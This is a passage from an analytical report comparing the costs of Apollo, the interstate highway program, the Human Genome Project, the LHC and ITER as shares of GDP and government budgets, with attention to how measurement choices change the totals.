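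Dreier's account of where the $160 million came from is open to some doubt. Apollo Explorer's *APPENDIX 5*, a copy of the chronology's funding table, lists requests of $29.5 million and $72.1 million for Apollo in FY1962 and labels the $160 million "final budget appropriation". Whatever its origin, the $160 million does not show what NASA committed. Dreier puts direct costs for that year at $496 million, three times as much.

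The table's column for NASA as a whole covers only the research and development account. Its total for 1960 to 1973 is given as $56 billion, but the entries add up to $41 billion, and the correct figure for the whole agency is $49.4 billion. The CRS report uses one of these partial entries, $4.5 billion, as NASA's total funding in FY1966. Dividing that by federal outlays would put the whole agency at 3.3% of the budget instead of 4.4%.

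These faults in the table have little effect on CRS's peak-year shares. The table's yearly figures for FY1965 to FY1969, which *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* reproduces, are within 1% of Dreier's direct costs, and in three of those five years they match to the nearest million dollars. The FY1966 figure is 11% below Dreier's full cost because it leaves out indirect costs. Including them raises the share of federal outlays from 2.2% to 2.5%, but the share of GDP still rounds to 0.4%.

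The omissions do distort the timing. In the older table, Apollo's share of GDP rises from 0.34% in FY1964 to 0.37% in FY1965 and 0.38% in FY1966. With construction and the other indirect costs included, it falls over the same years, from 0.48% to 0.43%. The share peaked five years before the first landing, while NASA was still building its launch facilities.

### Why the total can be $309 billion or $641 billion

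Adding Apollo's yearly shares of GDP gives a cumulative share of 3.25%. With calendar-year GDP as the denominator, the sum is 3.13%.

Dreier's own GDP-equivalent cost, $641.4 billion for 2019, gives a similar share. It is 2.98% of 2019 GDP, now listed in FRED as $21.54 trillion. The small shortfall probably arises because he published in mid-2019, before full-year GDP was known. His total is 3.1% of 2018 GDP. *Project Apollo 1960*, a later version of his spreadsheet, gives $655.1 billion for 2020, which is also 3.1% of that year's GDP. "About 3% of one year's GDP" is therefore a safe summary.

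The choice of costs matters more here than the choice of GDP series. The older NASA table would give a cumulative share of about 2.4%. Adding Gemini and the robotic probes to Dreier's Apollo figures would give about 3.6%, and NASA's outlays for FY1962 to FY1973 add up to 5.5%. Dividing the $25.8 billion total by a single year's GDP gives results ranging from 4.8% with FY1960 GDP to 1.9% with FY1973 GDP. With FY1966 GDP, it happens to give 3.3%, which is nearly right.

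The Planetary Society's current figure of $309 billion is Apollo's cost in 2025 prices. Dreier calculated it with NASA's New Start Index, which tracks the cost of aerospace labor and materials. He prefers that index to the consumer price index, which tracks the prices of what households buy. His figure reflects what Apollo's money bought, while the $641 billion reflects the program's burden on the economy.

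Dreier's data produce different totals depending on the measure and on what the total includes, and writers do not always keep them apart.

| Dreier's totals ($ billion) | Original dollars | 2019 prices | 2025 prices | Same share of GDP, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, direct costs | 20.6 | 209.0 | 249 | 505.2 |
| Apollo, all costs | 25.8 | 263.8 | 309 | 641.4 |
| Lunar effort, with Gemini and robotic probes | 28.0 | 288.1 | 338 | 702.3 |

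CBS News, for example, gives $702.3 billion as the GDP equivalent of Apollo, although that figure includes Gemini and the probes.

The choice of price index also affects the inflation-adjusted cost. CRS converted its $19.4 billion to $97.9 billion in 2008 prices, multiplying by five, while Dreier's conversion to 2019 prices multiplies by ten. Overall US prices did not come close to doubling between 2008 and 2019, so most of the difference comes from the index rather than the later date.

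The inflation-adjusted cost of $309 billion is for 2025 and the GDP-equivalent cost of $641 billion is for 2019, so comparing them directly understates the gap between the two methods. In 2019 terms, the GDP-equivalent cost was 2.4 times the inflation-adjusted one. The economy has grown considerably since then, and a cumulative share of 3.25% would be about $1.05 trillion at FY2026 GDP, or 3.4 times the $309 billion.

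The same gap appears in the cost of a single year. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier 2026) puts Apollo's peak at roughly $42 billion a year, adjusted for inflation. That would be 0.13% of GDP in FY2026. Apollo took 0.43% of GDP in FY1966, and the same share in FY2026 would be about $138 billion.

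## How large was the interstate highway program?

The interstate highway system is a network of about 43,000 miles of high-speed roads linking the main US cities. The states built it, and the federal government paid roughly nine-tenths of the cost. Federal interstate spending peaked relative to the economy in 1964, at a calculated 0.44% of GDP and 2.5% of federal outlays, slightly below Apollo's shares in the same year. Construction went on for decades, and by 1995 the program's cumulative share had reached about 7.6% of one year's GDP, more than twice Apollo's 3.25%.

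### The 1956 Act and the path of the money

Congress approved a 40,000-mile network in 1944 but set aside no money for it. States could build interstate routes only with the federal aid they already received for other major roads, which covered half the cost. By 1954 the states had finished less than 1% of the network, as David Lewis reported in *The Interstate Highway System* (1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

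The *Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956* set a goal of finishing the system in about 13 years and authorized money for each year. The sums began at $1.0 billion for FY1957, stayed at $2.2 billion a year from FY1960 to FY1967, and then tapered off, for a total of $24.8 billion. Another $175 million that Congress had already authorized for FY1957 brings the total to $25 billion, the figure in the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*.

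The Act also raised the federal share of the cost to 90%, or up to 95% in western states with a lot of federal land. It created the Highway Trust Fund, which receives federal taxes on motor fuel and other highway use and pays for federal highway aid. Representative Hale Boggs, who designed the fund, modeled it on the Social Security trust fund, according to *The Greatest Decade 1956-1966*. The fuel tax was initially 3 cents a gallon.

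The Treasury credited the tax receipts to the fund, and Congress authorized an amount for each year. The Bureau of Public Roads, which later became the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), then divided that amount among the states. A state proposed the exact route, signed the contracts and paid the contractors before sending vouchers to Washington for repayment. The Eno Center for Transportation's *The First Time the Highway Trust Fund Went Broke* (2019) quotes testimony in which the head of the federal highway program described this sequence. On $10 million of work, a state would normally get back $9 million.

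From FY1960 each state's portion depended on its share of the remaining cost of the whole system. This was meant to let all the states, including those with mountains or large cities, finish at about the same time. But as Lewis points out, a state could get more money by raising its own costs. Massachusetts estimated that, when its construction industry had spare capacity, every 10 cents it spent on interstates brought in 15 cents of state tax revenue. Lewis thinks such incentives probably explain a substantial part of the later growth in costs, especially for upgrading roads that were already open.

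### From $27 billion to $129 billion

Congress debated the program in 1955 and 1956 as a $27 billion project. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Golden Fleece* traces that figure to a Bureau of Public Roads estimate of $23.2 billion for 37,700 miles at mid-1954 prices. Lucius Clay, a retired general whom President Eisenhower had asked for a financing plan, added $4 billion for more urban routes and noted that this would not meet the full need. The Bureau's estimate left out 2,319 miles of urban routes that it had not yet chosen and assumed that most rural work would improve existing roads instead of building new ones.

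The first official cost estimate after the Act, in 1958, was already $37.6 billion. The last, in 1991, was $128.9 billion, of which $114.3 billion (89%) was federal. Both come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Part III* (1998), which also gives reasons for the increases from the 1968 estimate onward. The table below groups those reasons for the $78.9 billion rise since the 1965 estimate, and leaves out planning, research and other overheads.

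| Reason for the change, 1965 to 1991 estimates | $ billion | Share of net rise |
|---|---|---|
| Unit prices | 41.2 | 52.2% |
| Road and bridge design, extra interchanges, bridges and lanes | 17.2 | 21.8% |
| Land for the route | 8.0 | 10.2% |
| Social, economic and environmental considerations | 5.1 | 6.5% |
| New legislation and eligibility rules | 3.6 | 4.6% |
| Preliminary engineering | 3.6 | 4.5% |
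| Construction overruns | 2.6 | 3.3% |
| Changes to the system's routes | −2.5 | −3.1% |

Higher unit prices (the cost of a given amount of work or material) therefore account for about half of the rise, though this share is uncertain. In 1981 Congress narrowed the definition of a finished system, which cut the estimate by $14.9 billion, and FHWA subtracted all of that from the other categories. Without this cut, unit prices would account for 44% of the rise. On the other hand, some of the increase for land was presumably inflation too.

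Added mileage explains less of the cost increase than is commonly thought. Congress added 1,500 miles in 1968, and route changes accounted for $4.2 billion, about a third, of the increase in the 1970 cost estimate. Later changes more than reversed this.

Lewis's figures allow a rough separate check. He adjusts for inflation with an index of highway construction prices, which would put the 1958 estimate at about $145 billion in 1979 prices. By FY1981 the federal government had spent $176 billion in the same prices. Adding the states' tenth of the total and the $38.8 billion still needed gives about $234 billion, some 60% more than the 1958 estimate even after allowing for construction inflation. Inflation was a large part of the overrun, but the country also built a more expensive system than it had planned.

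Lewis also finds that the cost per unfinished mile rose from $4 million in 1959 to $20 million in 1979, in constant prices. This rise is a poor measure of how much the design changed, because much of the mileage left in 1979 was in cities, where building is expensive, and the figure includes upgrades to roads already open.

### Federal spending as a share of GDP

The Federal Highway Administration (1997) lists federal interstate spending for each year from 1953 to 1995. The total is $113.5 billion, within 1% of the federal part of the 1991 estimate. The table below shows selected years, with separate columns that include all the other highway aid FHWA administered. All shares are calculated using GDP and outlays from the same FRED series and Historical Tables as before.

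| Year | Interstate ($ million) | All FHWA ($ million) | Interstate, % of GDP | Interstate, % of federal outlays | All FHWA, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 439 | 1,376 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1959 | 1,838 | 3,091 | 0.37 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| 1960 | 1,601 | 2,551 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.48 |
| 1964 | 2,904 | 4,012 | 0.44 | 2.45 | 0.61 |
| 1966 | 3,054 | 4,300 | 0.39 | 2.27 | 0.55 |
| 1971 | 3,555 | 5,231 | 0.32 | 1.69 | 0.47 |
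| 1973 | 2,892 | 4,532 | 0.21 | 1.18 | 0.34 |
| 1980 | 4,384 | 9,870 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 1990 | 3,898 | 14,195 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 1995 | 1,571 | 19,438 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Total, 1953–95 | 113,490 | 320,406 | 7.6 (sum) | | 15.3 (sum) |

FHWA labels the rows only by year, and this section treats them as fiscal years. If they are calendar years, the 1964 peak is 0.42% of GDP and the cumulative share is 7.4%. The 1964 share of federal outlays hardly changes, because outlays were almost the same in FY1964 and FY1965.

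The choice between interstate spending and all federal highway aid makes a much bigger difference. Total highway aid was 38% larger than interstate spending in 1964, more than twice as large in 1980 and twelve times as large in 1995. Over the whole period, its cumulative share of GDP was double the interstate share. Using "federal highway spending" as the cost of the interstates therefore overstates that cost, especially for later years.

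Starting in 1982, FHWA lists interstate maintenance separately, and adding the $30.5 billion spent on it by 1995 would raise the cumulative share to about 8.2%. Adding the states' part of construction costs instead would raise it to about 8.6%.

As with Apollo, the peak year depends on which stage of spending is measured. A companion table from the Federal Highway Administration (1997) lists the interstate money the agency apportioned to the states each year, which peaked as a share of GDP in FY1960, at 0.47%. In current dollars, spending was highest in 1980, when it was 0.16% of GDP.

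Until FY1970 the main federal budget excluded trust funds, including the one that paid for the interstates, so budget totals published in the 1960s can't be used to calculate the program's share of federal spending. The Historical Tables include trust funds in total outlays for all years.

The interstate program's peak annual share of GDP was close to Apollo's and to the Manhattan Project's 0.38%, but its spending was spread over many more years. It exceeded 0.3% of GDP in 12 of the 13 years from 1959 to 1971 and 0.2% in every year from 1958 to 1973. The peak year made up 6% of the program's cumulative share, compared with 15% for Apollo and 38% for the Manhattan Project. The interstate program's annual shares add up to 7.6% of a year's GDP, which would be about $2.4 trillion at FY2026 GDP.

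The $114.3 billion federal cost equals 25% of FY1957 GDP but 1.9% of FY1991 GDP. Dollar totals understate how early the main effort came. By 1969, the original target date for completion, the government had spent 26% of the eventual total in dollars but 57% of the eventual total as a share of GDP. About three-quarters of the mileage was open in 1970.

### What the dedicated tax did and did not do

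The trust fund let the states plan years ahead. According to Lewis, once Congress had authorized money for a highway project, funding was virtually certain for the whole construction period. The states did not have to worry that Congress would spend the fuel tax on something else. But within three years, the tax brought in less than the program needed.

Under the 1956 Act's "Byrd Test", named after Senator Harry Byrd, the government had to cut the states' interstate money if forecasts showed the Highway Trust Fund running out in the coming year. In January 1958, that meant a cut of $600 million. Because the country was in recession, Congress waived the test for two years and instead authorized $800 million more for interstates (Eno Center for Transportation, *60 Years Ago Today*, 2019). Eisenhower signed the bill reluctantly and planned to ask for a tax increase after the recession.

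When President Eisenhower asked Congress in 1959 to raise the federal gas tax by 1.5 cents a gallon, congressional leaders, 29 governors and most highway groups opposed it. The administration then threatened to withhold new interstate money, halt new contracts for nine months and delay repayments to the states for work they had already paid for. By August, many governors were privately ready to drop their opposition. Congress agreed to a one-cent increase in September, and the administration asked for an advance of $359 million from general revenue to keep the highway trust fund solvent until the winter, when receipts would exceed payments.

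The extra cent was supposed to be temporary. The bill in the Senate Finance Committee's *Highway Revenue Act of 1959* (1959) set the 4-cent rate to expire in July 1961, but that rate was still in force when Lewis wrote in 1982.

The program slowed even with the new money. The government began to limit how fast states could sign contracts, and it apportioned 28% less interstate money in FY1961 than in FY1960. Spending fell 13% in 1960 and did not regain its 1959 share of GDP until 1963. The dedicated tax had not protected the program from a cut, but it gave Eisenhower a strong argument for raising revenue, because the law tied spending to the fund's balance and he could credibly threaten to stop construction.

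After that, growth in driving kept the fund healthy for more than a decade. But the tax was a fixed number of cents per gallon, while construction prices kept rising. Higher fuel prices in the 1970s also slowed the growth of driving and led people to buy more efficient cars. Between FY1970 and FY1981 the fund's receipts rose from $5.5 billion to $7.3 billion, but fell by half after adjusting for construction prices. The interstates' share of the fund's authorizations also fell, from around 65% before 1974 to less than half afterward, as Congress gave more to other highway programs. A dedicated levy for AI would have the same problem if its revenue grew more slowly than the cost of computing.

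The fund ran short again in 2008. This time Congress covered the gap from general revenue, and the government did not threaten to stop paying the states. The Eno Center for Transportation counts $144 billion of such transfers enacted from 2008 to 2015, and the 2021 infrastructure law added $118 billion, according to Planetizen's *To extend surface transit funding, senate leader suggests government bailout* (2026). Budget rules also made this easier than in 1959. Since 1970, moving general revenue into a trust fund has counted as a transfer within the government, so it does not add to the official deficit.

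The shortfall has continued long after the interstates were built. In July 2026 CBO found that a House highway bill would widen it even with new fees on electric vehicles, according to Roll Call's *CBO* (2026). In December Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee responsible for highways, suggested another transfer of up to $5 billion. Experts expect the part of the fund that pays for public transport to run out by late summer 2027.

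## How large were the Human Genome Project, the LHC and ITER?

The Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) and the ITER fusion reactor were far smaller than Apollo relative to the economies that paid for them. Even in an expensive year, each took less than 0.01% of its main funders' GDP, compared with 0.43% for Apollo in FY1966. Several countries funded each project, so no single country's GDP or budget is the right denominator.

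### The Human Genome Project

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy (DOE) led the Human Genome Project, the effort to read the 3 billion letters of human DNA. At the outset, Congress heard that the project would cost about $3 billion in FY1991 dollars and end by late 2005. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) announced that scientists had finished two and a half years early, for $2.7 billion in the same dollars.

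The U.S. Department of Energy's online table *Budget* gives each agency's funding by year. The shares below use outlays from the Historical Tables. GDP figures before FY2003 are estimates based on FRED's calendar-year data.

| Fiscal year | DOE ($ million) | NIH ($ million) | Total ($ million) | % of GDP (calculated) | % of federal outlays (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 27.9 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
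| 1991 | 47.4 | 87.4 | 134.8 | 0.0022 | 0.010 |
| 1995 | 68.7 | 153.8 | 222.5 | 0.0029 | 0.015 |
| 1999 | 89.9 | 225.7 | 315.6 | 0.0033 | 0.019 |
| 2002 | 90.1 | 346.7 | 434.3 | 0.0040 | 0.022 |
| 2003 | 64.2 | 372.8 | 437.0 | 0.0039 | 0.020 |

Funding rose every year, reaching its highest level in FY2003, when it was 0.0039% of GDP and 0.020% of federal outlays. Both shares were slightly higher in FY2002, because funding barely grew the following year while GDP and outlays grew more. (The two agencies' figures for FY2002 add up to $436.8 million, a little more than the printed total.) Over all sixteen years, the agencies provided $3.80 billion, a cumulative share of about 0.044% of one year's GDP. The same share of FY2026 GDP would be about $14 billion.

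The reported $2.7 billion is hard to reconcile with these yearly figures, which add up to $3.72 billion in nominal dollars from FY1990, the project's official first year. That total would equal $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars only if prices had averaged 38% above their 1991 level, but the GDP price index was only about 25% above that level even in 2003. Using that index, the total is roughly $3.2 billion in 1991 dollars, which is more than the original $3 billion. NIH may have used a price index for biomedical research, which rose faster, or counted a narrower set of costs. The claim that the project came in under budget depends on choices not explained in the announcement.

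The $3 billion covered more than the sequencing of one human genome, although writers also quote it as the price of that. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, human sequencing was only a small fraction of the sum, which also funded work such as studies of mice, flies and yeast, new laboratory technology, computing methods and research on ethics. By November 2002 the sequencing centers could produce finished sequence for less than 9 cents a letter. At that price, 3 billion letters would cost under $270 million, or about 7% of the two agencies' funding. The actual cost was higher because much of the sequencing was done earlier, at higher prices.

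In other respects the US total is too low. It excludes construction, which was a very small part of the budget, and all spending by other countries. Twenty centers in six countries did the sequencing, and the Wellcome Trust, a charity, led the British part. The National Human Genome Research Institute says precise accounting was difficult, especially across the international funders, though most people agree $3 billion is roughly right. The start date matters much less. Cook-Deegan recounts in *The Human Genome Project* that both agencies had budget lines for genome research by FY1988, but the two years before the official start add only $75 million.

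### The LHC: machine, detectors, tunnel and staff

The LHC accelerates protons around a 27-kilometer ring of superconducting magnets and collides them. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved it in 1994 and built it between 1996 and 2008. CERN's web page *The Large Hadron Collider* gives a construction cost of 4.33 billion Swiss francs, which covers only materials. An older version of the page also includes staff costs, for a total of 6.51 billion francs.

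| CERN's construction costs (CHF million) | Staff | Materials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and its areas, with research and testing | 1,224 | 3,756 | 4,980 |
| CERN's share of the detectors | 869 | 493 | 1,362 |
| CERN's share of computing | 85 | 83 | 168 |
| Total | 2,178 | 4,332 | 6,510 |

Staff therefore made up a third of the cost. CERN's *Cost comparisons* gives a rounded figure of $4 billion, or CHF 4.6 billion, which is close to the cost of materials alone.

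Even the larger total excludes most of the cost of the detectors, the instruments that record the collisions. Independent collaborations of research institutes built them, with CERN as one member of each. The detectors cost about CHF 1.5 billion together. CERN's share for materials was CHF 493 million, which also covered caverns and other infrastructure, so the other institutes paid at least CHF 1 billion. Adding their contribution raises the total to about CHF 7.5 billion, excluding their staff costs.

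CERN also didn't have to pay for a new main tunnel for the LHC. It reused the one it had dug for an earlier accelerator, the Large Electron-Positron Collider, as it had planned since the early 1980s. A country starting without a tunnel would have to add the cost of digging one.

Running the LHC is expensive compared with building it. CERN spent about CHF 1.1 billion a year directly on the LHC from 2009 to 2012, and six years at that rate would equal its entire construction bill. The Manhattan Project's plants cost far less to run than to build. A share that counts spending only until the end of construction therefore includes most of the Manhattan Project's cost but a much smaller part of the LHC's.

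CERN's members contribute in proportion to their GDP, according to *CERN Budget*, an outreach page by the physicist Cid Vidal. The LHC therefore takes the same share of each member's GDP as of their combined GDP. If Germany has a fifth of the combined GDP, for example, it pays a fifth of the cost.

CERN's construction costs averaged CHF 501 million a year over the thirteen years. The twenty member states' combined GDP was roughly CHF 18 trillion in 2005, so the average year's spending was about 0.003% of GDP. CERN's totals do not show spending in the peak year. If it was twice the average, or about CHF 1 billion, the peak share was about 0.006%. The share is unlikely to have been much higher, because CERN's entire budget is about €1.2 billion a year.

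The United States is not a CERN member, but it joined the LHC after Congress cancelled a larger American accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993. In a 1997 agreement with CERN, DOE and the National Science Foundation promised $531 million in money and equipment. Spread evenly over ten years, this would be $53 million a year, or about 0.0025% of FY2003 outlays and 0.0005% of GDP. The full $531 million would have been 0.025% of FY2003 outlays, slightly more than the Human Genome Project's share that year.

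### Why nobody knows what ITER costs

ITER is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as its heating systems put into the fuel. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which left in the late 1990s and later rejoined. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost as host, and the other six members bear 9.1% each.

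ITER's members contribute mostly parts instead of money. They divided the reactor into packages, and the central ITER Organization gave each package a value in an internal currency, the ITER Unit of Account, which determines how much credit a member receives for supplying it. The member orders the part from its own industry and pays whatever it costs, in its own currency. Magnets with the same value in units may cost much more to make in one country than in another.

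According to Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* (2018), ITER's members do not report their actual costs to the ITER Organization. They also price parts differently. The US Department of Energy (DOE) added nearly 50% for unforeseen costs, the EU added 10%, and South Korea, China and Japan added nothing. Physics Today reported in another article that in-kind parts make up more than 80% of ITER's total price. That article was about a €4.6 billion estimate that covered only the ITER Organization's own work in France.

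The central accounts are therefore a poor measure of the project's cost. The ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) records €386 million of cash contributions and €216 million of contributions in kind, a total of €602 million from all seven members. Yet the EU's ITER agency, Fusion for Energy, had a payments budget of about €700 million in 2024.

The members chose this arrangement because each wanted its own industry and scientists to learn how to build a fusion power plant, even though, according to the ITER Organization's *FAQs*, it made the project considerably more complex.

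### Estimates from €5.9 billion to $65 billion

The original 2001 estimate for building ITER was about €5.9 billion, of which Europe would pay €2.7 billion, according to Research Professional News (2017). Europe's estimates have risen a great deal since, though they do not all cover the same things.

| Year of estimate | Europe's cost (€ billion) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.7 | Construction |
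| 2010 | 6.6 | Construction until 2020 (a cap) |
| 2017 | 18.2 | All ITER obligations and related activities until 2035, in 2017 prices |
| 2018 | 11.7 | Construction from 2007 to 2035, with a 10% contingency |
| 2025 | 25.8 | Europe's contribution after the 2024 revision |

The €18.2 billion figure comes from the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings* (2025) and the €11.7 billion figure from *Physics Today*. The later figure is lower, presumably because it excludes the related activities and may use a different price basis. Inflation and a wider definition of the cost explain part of the almost tenfold difference between €2.7 billion and €25.8 billion.

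The current plan for the whole project, from July 2024, added about €5 billion to the cost and moved the start of operations from 2025 to 2034, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024). In *The ITER Project*, ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2024), blamed the pandemic, the difficulty of making first-of-a-kind parts, and poor quality in design and manufacturing. Lining the reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium accounts for about $1 billion of the increase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). The project's end also moved from 2042 to 2059, Science|Business reported in an article on the EU auditors' findings.

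No newer plan for the whole project appears to have replaced this one, as the 2025 revision concerns only Europe. According to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (Feore, 2026), the EU's auditors warned in October 2025 that the EU's contribution had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion. The project's total cost can't reliably be estimated by dividing this figure by Europe's 45% share, which would give €57 billion, because the EU's earlier long-term estimate included activities outside construction and its share of operating costs will be 34%, not 45%.

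DOE made a similar calculation in 2018. An official told the Senate that ITER would cost $65 billion to build, nearly three times the ITER Organization's estimate of $22 billion. DOE had started from $6.4 billion, the high end of its estimate for the American contribution, and scaled it up to all seven members. Dividing by the exact American share, 9.1%, would have given $70 billion.

Bernard Bigot, then ITER's director-general, replied that the cost had not gone up and the ITER Organization did not endorse DOE's figure. Physics Today scaled up the EU's €11.7 billion in the same way and got €25.6 billion. Bigot expected the real cost to be lower, because India, China, South Korea and Russia, which together bear 36% of the cost, paid 15% to 20% less for manufacturing than Europe. That adjustment lowers the total to about €24 billion, or $30 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

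Neither ITER's $22 billion estimate nor DOE's $65 billion estimate is very reliable. The EU-based figure is about a third higher than ITER's. DOE's estimate uses American prices for every member's work and includes an American safety margin. Removing a 50% margin alone would lower it to about $43 billion.

CRS gives ITER's initial cost estimate as $10 billion in one passage and $12 billion in another. Adding two later increases of $5.2 billion each to the first figure gives about $20 billion. In the other passage, CRS puts the 2014 estimate at $27 billion in 2023 prices, and adding the latest increase gives about $32 billion. Scaling up the current $6.5 billion estimate for the American share gives $71 billion. A ratio based on ITER's total cost could therefore vary by a factor of more than three. Each government's own spending is much better documented, so the ratios should compare that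 spending with the same government's GDP and budget.

### What the EU and the United States pay each year

Fusion for Energy's 2024 payments budget of €700 million was about 0.004% of the EU's GDP of roughly €18 trillion. About 80% of the agency's money comes from the EU through Euratom, its nuclear energy community, and about 20% from France. The EU's part, €560 million, was 0.29% of the roughly €196 billion in EU budget payments that Brussels Signal (2025) reports for that year. As a check, the EU's planned contribution of €5.61 billion for 2021 to 2027 averages about €800 million a year, close to the agency's budget.

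ITER's share of the EU budget looks large only because that budget is small. National governments do most public spending in Europe, and EU payments equal about 1.1% of the EU's GDP, while US federal outlays equal 23% of US GDP. A program that takes the same share of GDP in both places therefore takes a share of the EU budget about twenty times as large as its share of the US federal budget, so only the GDP shares can be compared directly.

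CRS lists American funding by fiscal year in 2023 prices, so each figure has to be converted to the prices of its own year before it is divided by that year's GDP. The highest figure is $280 million, in FY2020. Even unconverted, that is 0.0013% of FY2020 GDP and 0.0043% of federal outlays, which were unusually high because of the pandemic.

U.S. funding for ITER was a larger share of the federal budget in FY2014 than in FY2024. CRS gives an inflation-adjusted figure of $255 million for FY2014, which is about $198 million in 2014 dollars at the rate CRS uses for that year. That was 0.0011% of GDP and 0.0056% of federal outlays. In FY2024 Congress appropriated $240 million, or 0.0008% of GDP and 0.0036% of outlays.

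These payments will probably continue at a similar level for many years. DOE expects the American share of ITER to cost $6.5 billion in 2023 prices, two to three times its 2008 estimate. Congress had provided $3.1 billion of that by FY2024, and spreading the rest evenly over the years to 2040 gives about $210 million a year.

### How much smaller than Apollo?

The Human Genome Project makes a good worked example because its yearly costs are the clearest of the three.

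Apollo, FY1966: $3,334 million ÷ $780.5 billion = 0.427% of GDP

Human Genome Project, FY2003: $437 million ÷ $11,283.8 billion = 0.00387% of GDP

0.427 ÷ 0.00387 = 110

Apollo was therefore about 110 times as large as the genome project relative to the economy. In nominal dollars it was less than eight times as large, but GDP was more than fourteen times as high in FY2003 as in FY1966. At FY2026 GDP, the genome project's share would be about $1.2 billion a year, compared with $138 billion for Apollo.

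The same calculation for the other projects gives the last column below.

| Project and payer | Period | Cost per year | % of payer's GDP | Apollo's FY1966 share as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project, United States | FY2003 | $437 million | 0.0039 | 110 |
| LHC, CERN's members | 1996–2008 average | CHF 501 million | about 0.003 | about 150 |
| LHC, United States | Ten-year average, FY2003 GDP | $53 million | 0.0005 | about 900 |
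| ITER, EU agency | 2024 | €700 million | 0.004 | about 110 |
| ITER, United States | FY2014 | $198 million | 0.0011 | about 375 |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because the European figures for ITER are a payments budget, the American ones are appropriations, and the LHC figures are averages instead of peaks. These differences are far too small to explain a gap of two orders of magnitude. Even if the LHC's peak were twice its average, Apollo would still be about 75 times as large.

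### What sharing does to each payer's ratio

The effect of sharing depends on two things, the project's overall size and how the members divide the bill:

Payer's share of GDP = (C ÷ G) × (s ÷ g)

Here C is the project's cost in a year, G is the members' combined GDP, s is one member's share of the cost, and g is its share of the combined GDP. At CERN, s equals g, so the second term is 1 and every member pays the same share of its GDP.

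ITER's fixed shares place very different burdens on its members relative to GDP. South Korea owes the same 9.1% as the United States, but its economy is about a fifteenth of the size. A component therefore takes about fifteen times as large a share of GDP in South Korea if it costs the same to make in both countries, or somewhat less if Korean industry can make it more cheaply. France pays both through the EU and directly as host. Its direct payments were about €140 million in 2024, which brought its total to roughly 0.008% of its GDP, ten times the American share that year.

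Members' payments in any one year also do not match the agreed fractions. Europe's fraction is five times the American one, but in 2024 the European agency's payments budget was about three times the American appropriation. The fractions apply to the value of the work in ITER's internal units, while payments depend on local prices and on when each part is due.

Sharing can also raise the total cost. CRS lists the division of components among several partners as one cause of ITER's delays. But a small partner can still gain, since each member has access to all the results. If sharing had tripled ITER's cost, a member with a 9.1% share would still pay only 27% of the price of building it alone. American law also requires that the United States not be financially responsible for overruns on parts made in other countries.

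Cost sharing explains only part of the gap between ITER and Apollo. If the United States had paid for all of ITER in FY2014 at the rate it paid for its 9.1% share, it would have spent about $2.2 billion, or 0.0125% of GDP. Apollo spending in FY1966, as a share of GDP, was 34 times as large.

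## Which state programs took the largest shares, and for how long?

Of the six projects, Apollo took the largest share of GDP in a single year, and the interstate highways took by far the largest share in total. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the interstates all peaked between 0.38% and 0.48% of GDP, so they differed mainly in how long the spending lasted.

State programs have exceeded the 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP that writers often give as the peak for projects of this kind. In the 1950s, spending by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb project, stayed above the Manhattan Project's peak share for about six years. The whole US nuclear arsenal, including the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carried the weapons, cost roughly 2% of GDP a year for more than half a century.

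### The six projects in one table

The last column counts the years in which a project's share of GDP was more than half its own peak.

| Project | Peak-year share of GDP | Peak-year share of outlays | Cumulative share | Years above half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.48% (FY1964) | 2.7% (FY1965) | 3.25% | 7 |
| Interstate highways, federal spending | 0.44% (1964) | 2.5% (1964) | 7.6% | at least 13 |
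| Manhattan Project | 0.38% (FY1945) | 0.92% (FY1945) | 0.99% | 2 |
| Human Genome Project, US funding | 0.0040% (FY2002) | 0.022% (FY2002) | 0.044% | 13 |
| LHC, CERN's members | about 0.003% (average), perhaps 0.006% at peak | no common budget | about 0.04% | unknown |
| ITER, US contribution | 0.0011% (FY2014) | 0.0056% (FY2014) | about 0.01% to FY2024 | unknown |

Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the interstates had similar peak shares of GDP. Apollo still ranks first when measured by estimated payments instead of obligations, at 0.49% in FY1966. The other two are nearly tied for second. The Manhattan Project reached 0.42% in its most expensive twelve months, and the interstates also peaked at 0.42% if their figures are for calendar years.

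The Manhattan Project is far below the other programs in the second column because the wartime budget was so large. The programs differ most in the third column. The interstates' peak share of GDP was only 1.2 times the Manhattan Project's, but their cumulative share was almost eight times as large.

A long program can still take a very small share of GDP. The genome project's spending stayed above half its peak for as many years as the minimum estimate for the interstates, at about one-hundredth of their share of GDP. Federal energy research falls between the two. The Congressional Research Service puts its FY1980 peak at 0.1% of GDP and 0.5% of outlays, and its total from 1974 to 2008 at $118 billion in 2008 prices. That is more than the $98 billion it gives for Apollo, though Apollo's full cost would come to about $130 billion at the same conversion rate.

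The entries for the LHC and ITER are the least certain. CERN's published cost totals are not broken down by year. ITER is unfinished, and it takes a larger share of GDP in Europe than in the United States.

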